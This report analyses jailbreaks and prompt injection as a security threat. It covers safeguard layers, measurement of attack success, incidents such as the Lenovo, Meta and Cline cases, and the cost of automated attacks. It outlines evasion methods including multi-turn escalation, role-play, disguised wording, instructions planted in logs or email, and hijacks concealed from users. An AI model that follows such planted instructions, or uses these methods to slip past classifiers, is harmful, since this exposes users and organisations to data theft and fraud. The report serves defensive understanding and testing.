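# Jailbreaking as a cybersecurity threat: how automation changes the attacker's cost

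## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it has to get past

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user gives a language model to make it do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Language models are the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce text, and increasingly they also produce commands that other software carries out. The companies that train these models are called developers. A safeguard is any measure they use to prevent misuse, from training the model to refuse harmful requests to closing a user's account. A business or agency that builds a model into its own service, called a deploying organisation, inherits the developer's safeguards and can add its own.

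The word "jailbreak" covers both a shopper who gets a store's chatbot to write an obscene poem and an intruder who gets a powerful model to write code for breaking into a hospital's computer systems. A successful jailbreak doesn't by itself mean that a system has been broken into. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a 2026 Business Standard article, that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

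### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for working ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The model runs on the developer's servers. In a well-defended service, the request faces five layers of safeguards, though some services have fewer and the order can vary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI describes a similar set of trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of threats, which it then disrupts.

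The service checks the user's account before it examines the prompt. It may know the user's name, payment method, employer and past violations, and a developer can use that information to restrict dangerous abilities to people it has vetted. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The account check doesn't reveal intent. A criminal using a hijacked account looks like the customer who owns it, and a real customer can also intend harm.

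The next safeguard is the input classifier, a separate model that scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high. Fortune (2025) compares classifiers to extra security gates in front of the main model. A plain demand for ransomware is easy to classify, but an innocent question that opens a conversation leading to ransomware ten messages later is hard. A request for file-encryption code is also hard, because a backup company might send it in the same words. Security work is full of these dual-use requests, which serve both defenders and attackers.

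A developer therefore has to choose how readily the classifier blocks requests. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution, and it set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models. A wider margin catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic sends flagged Fable requests to another model, Opus 4.8, so users do not always get a flat refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early count that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. That figure gives a rough idea of the nuisance to users, but not of how many flagged requests were harmful or how many harmful requests went through.

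Keeping a safeguard secret also helps protect it. When OpenAI released a set of safety classifiers with their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune that the release would help attackers as well as defenders. Someone with a copy of a classifier can look for its weaknesses without being monitored. This concern applies to services that run those classifiers or closely related ones.

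If the request gets through, the main model receives it along with the rest of the conversation and the system prompt, which contains the deploying organisation's standing instructions. The next safeguard is the model's trained refusal. Because the model has the whole conversation as context, it can detect a gradual shift toward harm that an input classifier scoring one message at a time could miss. But it usually cannot check what a user tells it, such as a claim to have permission to test a company's network. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that this newer model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

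The output classifier scores the model's answer, so it can recognize ransomware code however oddly the user phrased the question. It can still miss a disguised answer or a fragment that looks harmless by itself, such as one routine from a larger program. Some newer classifiers use the model's internal signals as well as text, and OpenAI added classifiers of this kind with GPT-5.6.

The last safeguard is the review of logs after a conversation ends. ITPro reports that OpenAI uses both automatic and human-led review for enforcement. Reviewers can compare many conversations, so they may notice three hundred failed attempts in one afternoon, or five fragments of code that together form a weapon. The developer can then close the account and repair the weakness, but it cannot take back code the attacker already has. An attacker who wants a single answer can accept losing the account the next day,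 while one who wants a steady supply also has to avoid the reviewers' notice.

### Prompt injection and other neighbours

Three other attacks resemble jailbreaks, and press coverage often mixes them up.

Prompt injection places instructions in content that an application processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator or user. For example, an outsider might send an employee an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the company's invoices. When the employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the email, the assistant forwards the invoices. The employee is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The two attacks also have different causes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. A model that could perfectly separate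 data from instructions would resist the malicious email but could still be jailbroken, because the jailbreaker's instructions arrive through the channel meant for instructions.

Security bodies do not agree on terminology. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a nonprofit whose lists of software risks many auditors treat as a baseline, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection". OWASP (2026) replaced that edition of the list in August 2026. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, reports that the new edition keeps the classification, treating jailbreaking as the subset of direct injection that aims to make the model violate its safety protocols. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in web pages, documents or emails that the model reads.

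NIST, by contrast, classifies a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", meaning an attack by the system's primary user. It reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt. These categories can overlap, because NIST also describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct techniques, each of which can aid the other. This report uses the narrower definitions from here on: a jailbreak comes from the user, and a prompt injection comes from content that the application processes.

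OWASP counts jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, so its ranking of prompt injection as the top risk reveals little about jailbreaks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

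An attacker who extracts a system prompt steals the deploying organisation's hidden instructions, perhaps to copy a product or to plan a later attack. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The wording tricks overlap with those used in jailbreaking, but the model need not produce anything that the developer forbids. OWASP's 2026 list puts the problem under "Hidden Context Exposure", and Respan relays OWASP's standing advice never to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control.

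An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by changing the model itself, without any clever input. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it further until it stops refusing. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention and notes that the fine-tuning services some developers sell can serve the same purpose. Running the model on their own machine also lets the attacker avoid the developer's account check, classifiers and log review.

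### Why refusal training leaves gaps

A developer first trains a model on an enormous quantity of text, which gives it knowledge of languages, codes, slang and technical fields. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of example conversations and people's judgements of which of several answers is better. Refusal comes mostly from this later round, where the model learns from examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to decline similar requests. Nobody has defined what counts as similar, and the model contains no rule that an engineer could read and check for gaps.

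There are practically unlimited ways to word a request. A request with twenty places where either of two words would do has 2^20 versions, a little over a million, before anyone changes the order, the language or the number of messages. No training set covers them all, so the developer relies on the model to generalise from the examples it has seen. It mostly does, which is why crude attempts tend to fail.

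NIST describes two ways that safety training fails to generalise. One is mismatched generalization, where an input is unlike anything in the safety training but well within what the model learned from the larger body of text, so the model can interpret the request and does not refuse it. A developer can close that gap, and perhaps some similar ones, by adding the new form to the training examples. The other is competing objectives, where an attacker exploits the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. This gap is harder to close because following instructions is what makes the model useful, and training too hard against it produces an assistant that refuses legitimate requests from people such as nurses and network engineers.

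A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Kumari notes that a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone modifies or repeats it.

The known jailbreak techniques fall into five broad groups: reframing the request, for example as role-play; disguising its wording; working up to it gradually over several messages; putting false examples in the conversation; and automatically searching for inputs that work.

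### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as an attack success rate. Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, give the standard formula:

ASR = Σ E(x, A(M, x)) / |D|

D is a list of forbidden requests and x is one of them. A is the attack, M is the target model, and A(M, x) is the response the attack gets from the model for request x. E is the judge, a model or person that returns 1 if the response counts as a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the share of requests that score 1. Other studies count attempts instead of requests, which can give a very different number for the same attack.

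The formula does not specify how many attempts A may contain. If an attack works on 2% of tries, and the tries are independent, about 2 requests in 100 succeed when each gets one try. With 114 tries per request, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^114, or about 90%. A report of "90% success" could therefore describe a technique that nearly always works on the first try, or one that nearly always fails but was repeated more than a hundred times. If a service closes accounts after ten suspicious messages, the first technique would usually succeed, while the second would probably lose the account first.

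Ran and colleagues reviewed about ninety papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreed way to judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Some researchers had people read the responses, which is accurate but slow; one study paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. Others counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, and others used a chat model or a text classifier to judge it. The phrase method costs almost nothing but makes obvious mistakes. One widely copied list left out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a response that declined in those words could be counted as a jailbreak. Commercial moderation tools make the opposite error and can miss a successful jailbreak that contains no overtly harmful language.

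A failed attack that the judge counts as a success is called a false positive, and the chance of getting at least one grows with each try. If the attack in the earlier example never worked but the judge wrongly passed 2% of failures, the reported success rate after 114 tries would again be 90%, assuming the errors are independent. Careful researchers have people check the supposed successes, and they state whether any answer other than a refusal counted as a success or only help that a criminal could actually use.

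Published figures often leave out some of these details. Kumari repeats Anthropic's result that its classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, but doesn't give the number of attempts per request. If 4.4% were the chance of success on each independent try, an attacker would need 52 tries for a 90% chance of success, compared with two at the old rate. But real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail every time, and an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than one who keeps trying without adapting.

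A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker who finds one can reuse it for many questions without searching for a new technique each time. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so two claims of a universal jailbreak may not be comparable. NIST distinguishes universality from transferability, which means that an attack also works on models other than the one it was found on.

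### Three attackers

How much a safeguard is worth depends on who is trying to get past it, and three imaginary attackers make the differences concrete.

The curious customer has seen a trick on social media and tries it on a company's chatbot to see whether it works. This person has no special skill, makes perhaps five attempts and stands to gain a funny screenshot. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, as in the attack above, five attempts give about a 10% chance that at least one works.

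The criminal without model expertise wants money. This attacker may know a good deal about fraud or stolen passwords but doesn't know how a language model works, and so copies or buys techniques that others have found. A hundred attempts are affordable if the proceeds cover them, and if each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 87%. A closed account or a technique the developer has already blocked stops this attacker more often than the low odds of a single attempt do.

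The skilled team understands models, writes its own software and has months to work. It might work for a government, a criminal group or the developer itself, since developers hire such teams to find weaknesses before others do. It can practise on open-weight models and spread its attempts over many accounts. In a thousand independent tries, the attack that works 2% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities that actors with more time, resources or luck could exploit, so this team may still be able to jailbreak a model that has passed a week of testing.

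## What a bypass can do in customer support, business automation and security work

A model's permissions, meaning the data it can read and the actions it can take, limit the damage an attacker can do after getting past its safeguards. A model with no connections to other systems can only produce text. If the deploying organisation connects it to a refund system, a mailbox or a code repository, the attacker may be able to use those too.

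In December 2023, a visitor got a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. The bot had no means of completing a sale, so the dealer suffered only some embarrassment. If a shop gave a similar bot a refund tool, the possible loss would depend on the tool's limits. If the tool paid at most $100, and only to the card that bought the item, a perfect jailbreak would earn $100 per order. Without those limits, the same jailbreak could drain the shop's account.

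The table gives typical permissions for three deployments, though each organisation sets its own.

| Deployment | What the model can read | What it can change | What a bypass can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Orders, customer messages, returns policy | Refunds, delivery addresses, sometimes login details | A rude reply, an unearned refund, another customer's data or account |
| Automation agent | Mail, shared documents, internal databases | Outgoing mail, business records, payments | Leaked documents, messages in an employee's name, an unauthorised payment |
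| Security assistant | Alerts, logs, suspicious files, source code | Alert status, access to machines, code changes | A hidden intrusion, approval of malicious code, a list of unrepaired weaknesses |

Criminals also jailbreak general-purpose assistants to attack other people, and then no deploying organisation's permissions stand in the way.

### A support assistant that issues refunds

Anyone who can open a company's website can try to jailbreak its support assistant, and some may only want free computing. A CIO.com article, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), describes outsiders using a support bot for unrelated work at the company's expense. It also warns of "denial of wallet" attacks, which flood a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up the bill. The article classes freeloading as a form of prompt injection. But the user types the request,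 so it is a jailbreak if the bot has instructions to stick to its subject, and not a bypass at all if it doesn't.

The company also loses money when a jailbreak produces a false refund. If the assistant can look up any order, not just those of the signed-in customer, a jailbreaker could harm other customers by collecting their names, addresses and purchase records.

An ordinary programming flaw made it easy for researchers at the security firm Pen Test Partners to jailbreak Eurostar's support chatbot. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the service properly validated only the most recent messages in a conversation, so a user could insert a malicious prompt into an older one. Eurostar says customer data was never at risk. If so, the researchers could make the chatbot misbehave but could take little from it.

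Researchers demonstrated a more serious attack on Lenovo's support bot, Lena. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) records that they combined manipulation of the bot with cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which a browser runs displayed text as code. An attacker could use the combination to steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, and potentially gain access to corporate systems. Lenovo has patched the flaw. OECD calls the attack "prompt injection", but the manipulation came from the person chatting, so it was a jailbreak in the narrower terms used here. Lena did not need access to corporate systems for the attack to work, because the attacker would have used the access of whoever's browser displayed the bot's output. An organisation that lists a bot's permissions therefore has to include what other software does with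 the bot's text.

In a much larger incident in 2026, attackers did not need a jailbreak. Meta ran an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask it to send a password reset link to an email address. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not check whether the address belonged to the account because of a bug in a separate piece of code. Attackers named someone else's account, gave their own address and received the link.

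Gizmodo reports from another of Meta's filings that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. It may have started earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March. The attackers' only extra step was to use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, so that they appeared to be near the account's owner. SecurityWeek lists the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior US Space Force official among the victims, and reports that attackers sold some high-profile accounts on the dark web. The intruders could see private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, but Meta does not know what they looked at.

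Meta puts the number of affected accounts at 20,225 and calls this an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. The figure covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Meta maintains that attackers could not enter accounts that had it. Security researchers dispute this, and Tangermann (2026) explains in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that attackers could have completed the second check themselves once they had changed the email address on an account. If the researchers are right, 20,225 is not an upper bound, because it leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication.

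Meta attributed the incident to a bug, though press reports of hackers tricking a chatbot made it sound like a jailbreak. The company has an interest in blaming a bug rather than its AI product, but its response fits the explanation. It switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding links, and promised to fix the address check before relaunching. More refusal training would have been a poor remedy because the tool was meant to send reset links.

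Support bots also cause losses with no attacker involved. In 2025 the bot of Anysphere, the start-up behind the coding assistant Cursor, told users about a device limit that was not company policy. This led to a customer backlash and cancelled subscriptions (CX Network, *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*). In Fortune, Amiram Shachar, head of the security company Upwind, compared the case with an Air Canada chatbot that described a refund policy the airline did not have. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for that answer. CX Foundation (2026) notes that the airline had argued, without success, that the bot was responsible for its own actions. It also reports that Facebook's support agent gave a customer an invented ticket number in April 2026. All of these are plain errors, and a jailbreak classifier would find nothing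 wrong with the customers' questions. The Air Canada customer had asked in good faith, and someone who had manipulated the bot into making the promise would presumably have a weaker claim.

### An automation agent that reads the mail

An automation agent reads the mail and documents of a company's own employees and works on their behalf. It calls internal tools, which are programs that file an invoice, change a record or send a message. Employees seldom need a jailbreak to see what the company already lets them see, but they might use one when the agent has wider access than they do. For example, a clerk who cannot open the salary database might jailbreak an agent that can, which would harm the clerk's colleagues.

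Outsiders are the bigger worry because they can send messages to the mailbox the agent reads. NIST calls prompt injections aimed at agents "agent hijacking." The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer. The misuse happens with the permissions of a legitimate employee at a legitimate company, so an account check leads to that employee. The employee may be blamed at first, but the company and anyone whose data was in the files bear the losses.

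Much of the evidence on how often this works comes from contests, because there are few clear public cases of prompt injection. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute hosted the competition, and Gray Swan (2025), the security start-up that organised it, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. A business would have to report some of these successes to a regulator. In one, an agent retrieved another patient's medical record without permission, and others involved illegal financial transactions.

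The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. That suggests incoming material such as email is a bigger risk to a company than its own staff. The percentages need some care because the article gives an overall average of 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, so the two figures must be based on different counts. Participants also chose their own methods and targets, and the indirect attacks may have had easier goals.

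A hijacked agent does more damage if its user doesn't notice. An employee who asks for a summary and gets a strange reply about invoices may stop the agent and call the IT department, so a company that relies on employees to spot hijackings is vulnerable to attackers who hide them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a later public competition in which attackers had to hijack the agent and also conceal this from the user. Their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model resisted them all.

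Automation agents can also leak data without being attacked. Tangermann relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people who weren't authorised to see it. His summary mentions no attacker, which suggests the agent made an error. An attacker in control of the agent would have had the same access, which was enough to cause what Meta treated as a critical security incident.

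### A security assistant that triages alerts or reviews code

Attackers write much of what a security assistant reads. The assistant processes phishing emails, malicious files, log entries left by intruders, and code that strangers submit to a project. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, and the company can't withhold this material because the assistant's job is to examine it.

An intruder might plant an instruction in a log entry telling an AI assistant to treat the surrounding activity as routine maintenance. An assistant with read-only access might then write a reassuring summary, but a careful analyst could still check the log. An assistant that can close alerts might remove the only warning anyone would have seen, giving the intruder more time to steal data. If the assistant can disconnect machines, an attacker could try to get it to cut off healthy ones. If it can approve code,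 the harm spreads to everyone who runs the company's software.

Company staff may also try to jailbreak the assistant, sometimes because its safeguards block legitimate security work. Many failures don't require a bypass. The assistant can miss a real attack, overwhelm analysts with false alarms, or call flawed code safe. An analyst can't tell from a wrong summary whether an attacker caused it.

The closest documented case involves Cline, an AI coding tool whose makers used an AI bot to triage bug reports that the public filed in its code repository. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an outsider could take control of the bot through a prompt injection. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown person exploited the same flaw and published an unauthorised version of Cline on npm,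 the public registry from which developers download software packages. For about eight hours, every developer who updated Cline also received OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for.

The attack combined the prompt injection with weaknesses in the project's build system and its handling of credentials, so control of a bot that sorted bug reports led to the ability to publish the product. An advisory in the AI Incident Database confirms that the intruder used a compromised publishing token, a kind of password for releasing software. The database also includes Khan's statement that he tested his findings on a copy of the repository, not on Cline itself.

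The victims were mostly developers at other organisations, who had no control over what the bot could access. They were lucky that the payload was not worse, since an attacker who can add one program to an update can add a more harmful one. Cline revoked the token, removed the AI triage process and stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, but these changes did not make the model better at refusing.

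### Why single-prompt tests understate exposure

A buyer checking how easily a model can be jailbroken will usually find a score from single-prompt tests, where the tester judges one reply to one message. Real attackers can send more messages and adapt each one to the last reply. The model's earlier answers also become part of the conversation and can make the next step look like a natural continuation. Support assistants and most other business deployments are built around conversations, so attackers will face them over a series of messages.

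Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured the difference for Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, for a total of 30,090. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt from one message to the next. The table shows attack success rates for nine of the models, as a share of single prompts in the first column and of multi-turn attacks in the second.

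| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
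| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

A company comparing GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite on single-prompt scores would conclude that GPT-5.4 was about twelve times harder to jailbreak, but in the multi-turn test GPT-5.4 failed three times as often as Nova 2 Lite. The two Grok rows are the same model with reasoning on and off, and turning it on roughly halved the multi-turn failure rate. An organisation that switches reasoning off to save money or time may not know that it is also changing the model's resistance to attack.

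Amazon's three Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test than in the single-prompt test, which seems to contradict the idea that conversation always favours the attacker. Conley and Chang do not explain why. The gap may partly reflect the test material rather than the number of turns, because the single prompts and multi-turn attacks were separate sets and the researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The study suggests that a single-prompt score can mislead in either direction, though for most of the models tested it understated the risk. The same researchers found a more uniform pattern in an earlier study of open-weight models, which CFO Dive reports were two to ten times as vulnerable over several turns as they were to single prompts.

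Attack success depended more on the model than on the tactic. Average success rates across all the models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, while within each tactic the weakest and strongest models differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points. An attacker who can choose among companies may therefore gain more by finding one with a weak model than by perfecting a technique.

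These rates do not translate directly into incidents. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts, filters and other software that surround them in a real service. Its forbidden content also included profanity, hate speech and specialised advice, and swearing by a support bot is a much smaller problem than leaking information. Attacks meant to extract hidden instructions worked in 31 of 75 tries, but the loss depends on what the deploying organisation has put in those instructions. However, the multi-turn figures count individual attacks, and conversations contained nearly five on average, so the chance that a conversation includes at least one success could be higher than the table suggests. Developers have released newer models since the tests.

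Agents that call tools have a related testing problem. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticises benchmarks that grade only an agent's next tool call after an attack, because the harmful call may come three steps later, be made through a different tool, or happen as a side effect. An automation agent could pass by opening a document as its user asked, then send it to an outsider two steps later, when grading has stopped.

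Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, tests models with repeated attacks. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often prompt injections compromise a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. At the other end, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has a rate of 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

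Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, which matters most to companies that host a model themselves. These companies may not have a developer's classifiers or log review, so they depend heavily on the model's default resistance. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, made a similar point about third parties that deploy such models. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership does not seem to have skewed that result in Nvidia's favor.

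If every attack had the same independent chance of working, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks would correspond to about 0.16% per attack, compared with 17% for the Nvidia model. An attacker would then need around 450 attacks for an even chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. But an automation agent that opens every message sent to a large company gives outsiders many chances to attack, and a program can write and send 450 emails in an afternoon.

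## How automation turns the attacker's labour into computing cost

A person who jailbreaks a model by hand has to come up with an attempt, send it, judge the reply, and remember what failed to improve the next attempt. Software can now do all four jobs. A program, often itself a language model, proposes an attempt, the target model answers, and an automated judge scores the answer. The program uses the score to propose its next attempt. This repeats until the judge scores an answer as a success or the attacker reaches the attempt budget, the number of attempts they can afford.

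Developers run the same loop against their own models to find weaknesses before attackers do, a practice called automated red-teaming. Most of the evidence on attackers' costs comes from these tests, because criminals don't publish what they spend.

Of the attacker's tasks, sending attempts is the easiest to automate and inventing them is the hardest. The crudest programs change a request's wording at random, while better ones have a language model read the refusal and rewrite the attempt. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people are still better at inventing attacks in some ways. They reuse a trick that they found on an earlier request, and they have found some strategies that automated systems tend not to come up with. In the paper's experiments, the attacking model could see its earlier attempts, the replies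 and the judge's feedback, but it started afresh with each harmful request. The paper also cites evidence that the best language models attack about as well as experienced human testers.

### What a hundred tries cost

Suppose that every try has the same chance p of success and that no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

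chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical attack that works 1% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries, a 90% chance in 230, and a 99% chance in 459. The first success takes an average of 1/p tries, where p is the chance of success on each try. That average is 100 here, though about 37% of attackers would still have no success after 100 tries.

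If a person spends five minutes on each jailbreak attempt and their time is worth $40 an hour, 100 attempts take a little over eight hours and cost about $333. If software makes each attempt for $0.02, 100 attempts cost $2. When both succeed 1% of the time, one success costs an average of $333 by hand and $2 with software. The software would still break even if only about one attempt in 17,000 worked, because $333 covers almost 17,000 automated attempts.

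That comparison slightly favours the software, because a person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 100 tries. The $0.02 also has to cover the model that proposes prompts, the target model and the judge model.

### Discovery and reuse

An attacker pays a fixed cost once to discover a jailbreak, then a much smaller marginal cost each time they use it. If discovery costs F and each use costs m, n uses cost F + nm in total, or F/n + m each.

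If the attacker in the example spends ten hours setting up the software, that takes $400 of their time. Finding one jailbreak then costs $402, compared with $333 by hand, and finding two costs $404, compared with $667. An attacker who gets the software from somebody else avoids most of the $400 and spends less than they would by hand, even on the first jailbreak.

If the first discovery is a universal jailbreak, a thousand further questions at $0.02 each bring the total from $402 to $422, or about 42 cents per question. But a person who found the same jailbreak by hand could reuse it just as cheaply, and anyone who copies one from social media pays almost nothing for discovery. Automation instead lowers the cost of finding a replacement when the old jailbreak stops working, so a developer who repairs a weakness gains less time than before.

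*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports that discovery with its research system cost about $116, after which testing each further model cost $1 to $3. These figures cover computing but not the researchers' salaries, which would surely have come to much more. Still, at $40 an hour, $116 pays for less than three hours of a person's work.

Reuse is less dependable than the sum F + nm implies. When Gautam and colleagues resent their saved prompts to two well-defended OpenAI models, a given prompt worked only about 29% of the time on one and 43% on the other. They attribute this to randomness in how models generate text. If all the saved prompts had the same odds, an attacker would need between two and four sends per success, which at $0.02 a call is still less than $0.10. The extra refusals matter more to an attacker trying not to be noticed.

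Attackers without expertise can also benefit from automation. In tests on 15 open-weight models, software that learned which known jailbreaks to use reached average success rates as high as 97%.

### Why some requests never yield

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to work, but real tries are neither. Two tries with the same wording share its flaws, and a developer who notices the attack can make later tries less likely to succeed.

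Requests also differ widely in how well the model's training guards against them. Suppose half the requests on a list succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never succeed. The average chance is still 1% per try, so the formula predicts success on half the list after 69 tries and on practically all of it after 1,000. The actual figure after 69 tries would be about 38%, and it would never pass 50% however much the attacker spent. The attacker wastes money on every try at the second half, and can't tell in advance which requests are in it.

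In real lists, the odds of success vary across a whole range rather than falling into two groups. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the consequences, partly from tests of leading models on 159 harmful requests. For any one request the simple formula held, and each try reduced the chance of still having no success by the same proportion. The average over all the requests improved much more slowly, following a power law, which means the attacker has to multiply the number of tries, not just add to it, to get the same improvement again. If ten times as many tries halve the remaining failures, the next halving takes a hundred times as many as at the start, and the one after that a thousand times as many. The attacker spends most of the money on the hard requests because the easy ones succeed early.

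One tested model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law on average because it had too few of the extremely well-protected requests that slow the curve.

### How success grows with more samples

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that a good attack can remove that slow tail. They sent harmful requests from two public collections to open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They drew many responses to each request and counted a success if a judge model found at least one of them harmful. They tested the requests both alone and with software-generated attack text added. They call the added text prompt injection, though it comes from the user.

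With the plain requests, the share that still had no success after k samples followed a power law:

remaining failures ≈ C × k^(−ν)

C and ν (nu) are constants that the researchers fit to the results, and a larger ν means a faster fall. With strong attack text, the mid-sized models followed a different curve:

remaining failures ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The new factor shrinks by the same proportion with every sample. If μ (mu) is 0.01, for example, it halves every 69 samples and soon shrinks faster than the power law.

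Halder and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Kempner Institute, attribute the difference between the two curves to the best-protected requests. Without attack text, some requests are so unlikely to get a harmful answer that even thousands of samples rarely produce one. Strong attack text gives every request at least some minimum chance of a harmful answer, so repeated sampling reduces the number of requests that have not yet produced one at a steady rate. An attacker who has found good attack text therefore gets more from each additional dollar of sampling than one who only repeats the plain request.

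The change depended on the strength of the model. Under attack, the small model Llama-3.2-3B switched to the fast curve, while a stronger OpenAI model that the researchers label GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the slow one. The researchers did not test additional defences, such as classifiers. They also used general-purpose attack text, so an attack built for a particular model might do better.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both curves. He tested random variations of up to 400 harmful requests on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 variations per request on two of the models. He found no constant ν. On the smaller of those two models, ν rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

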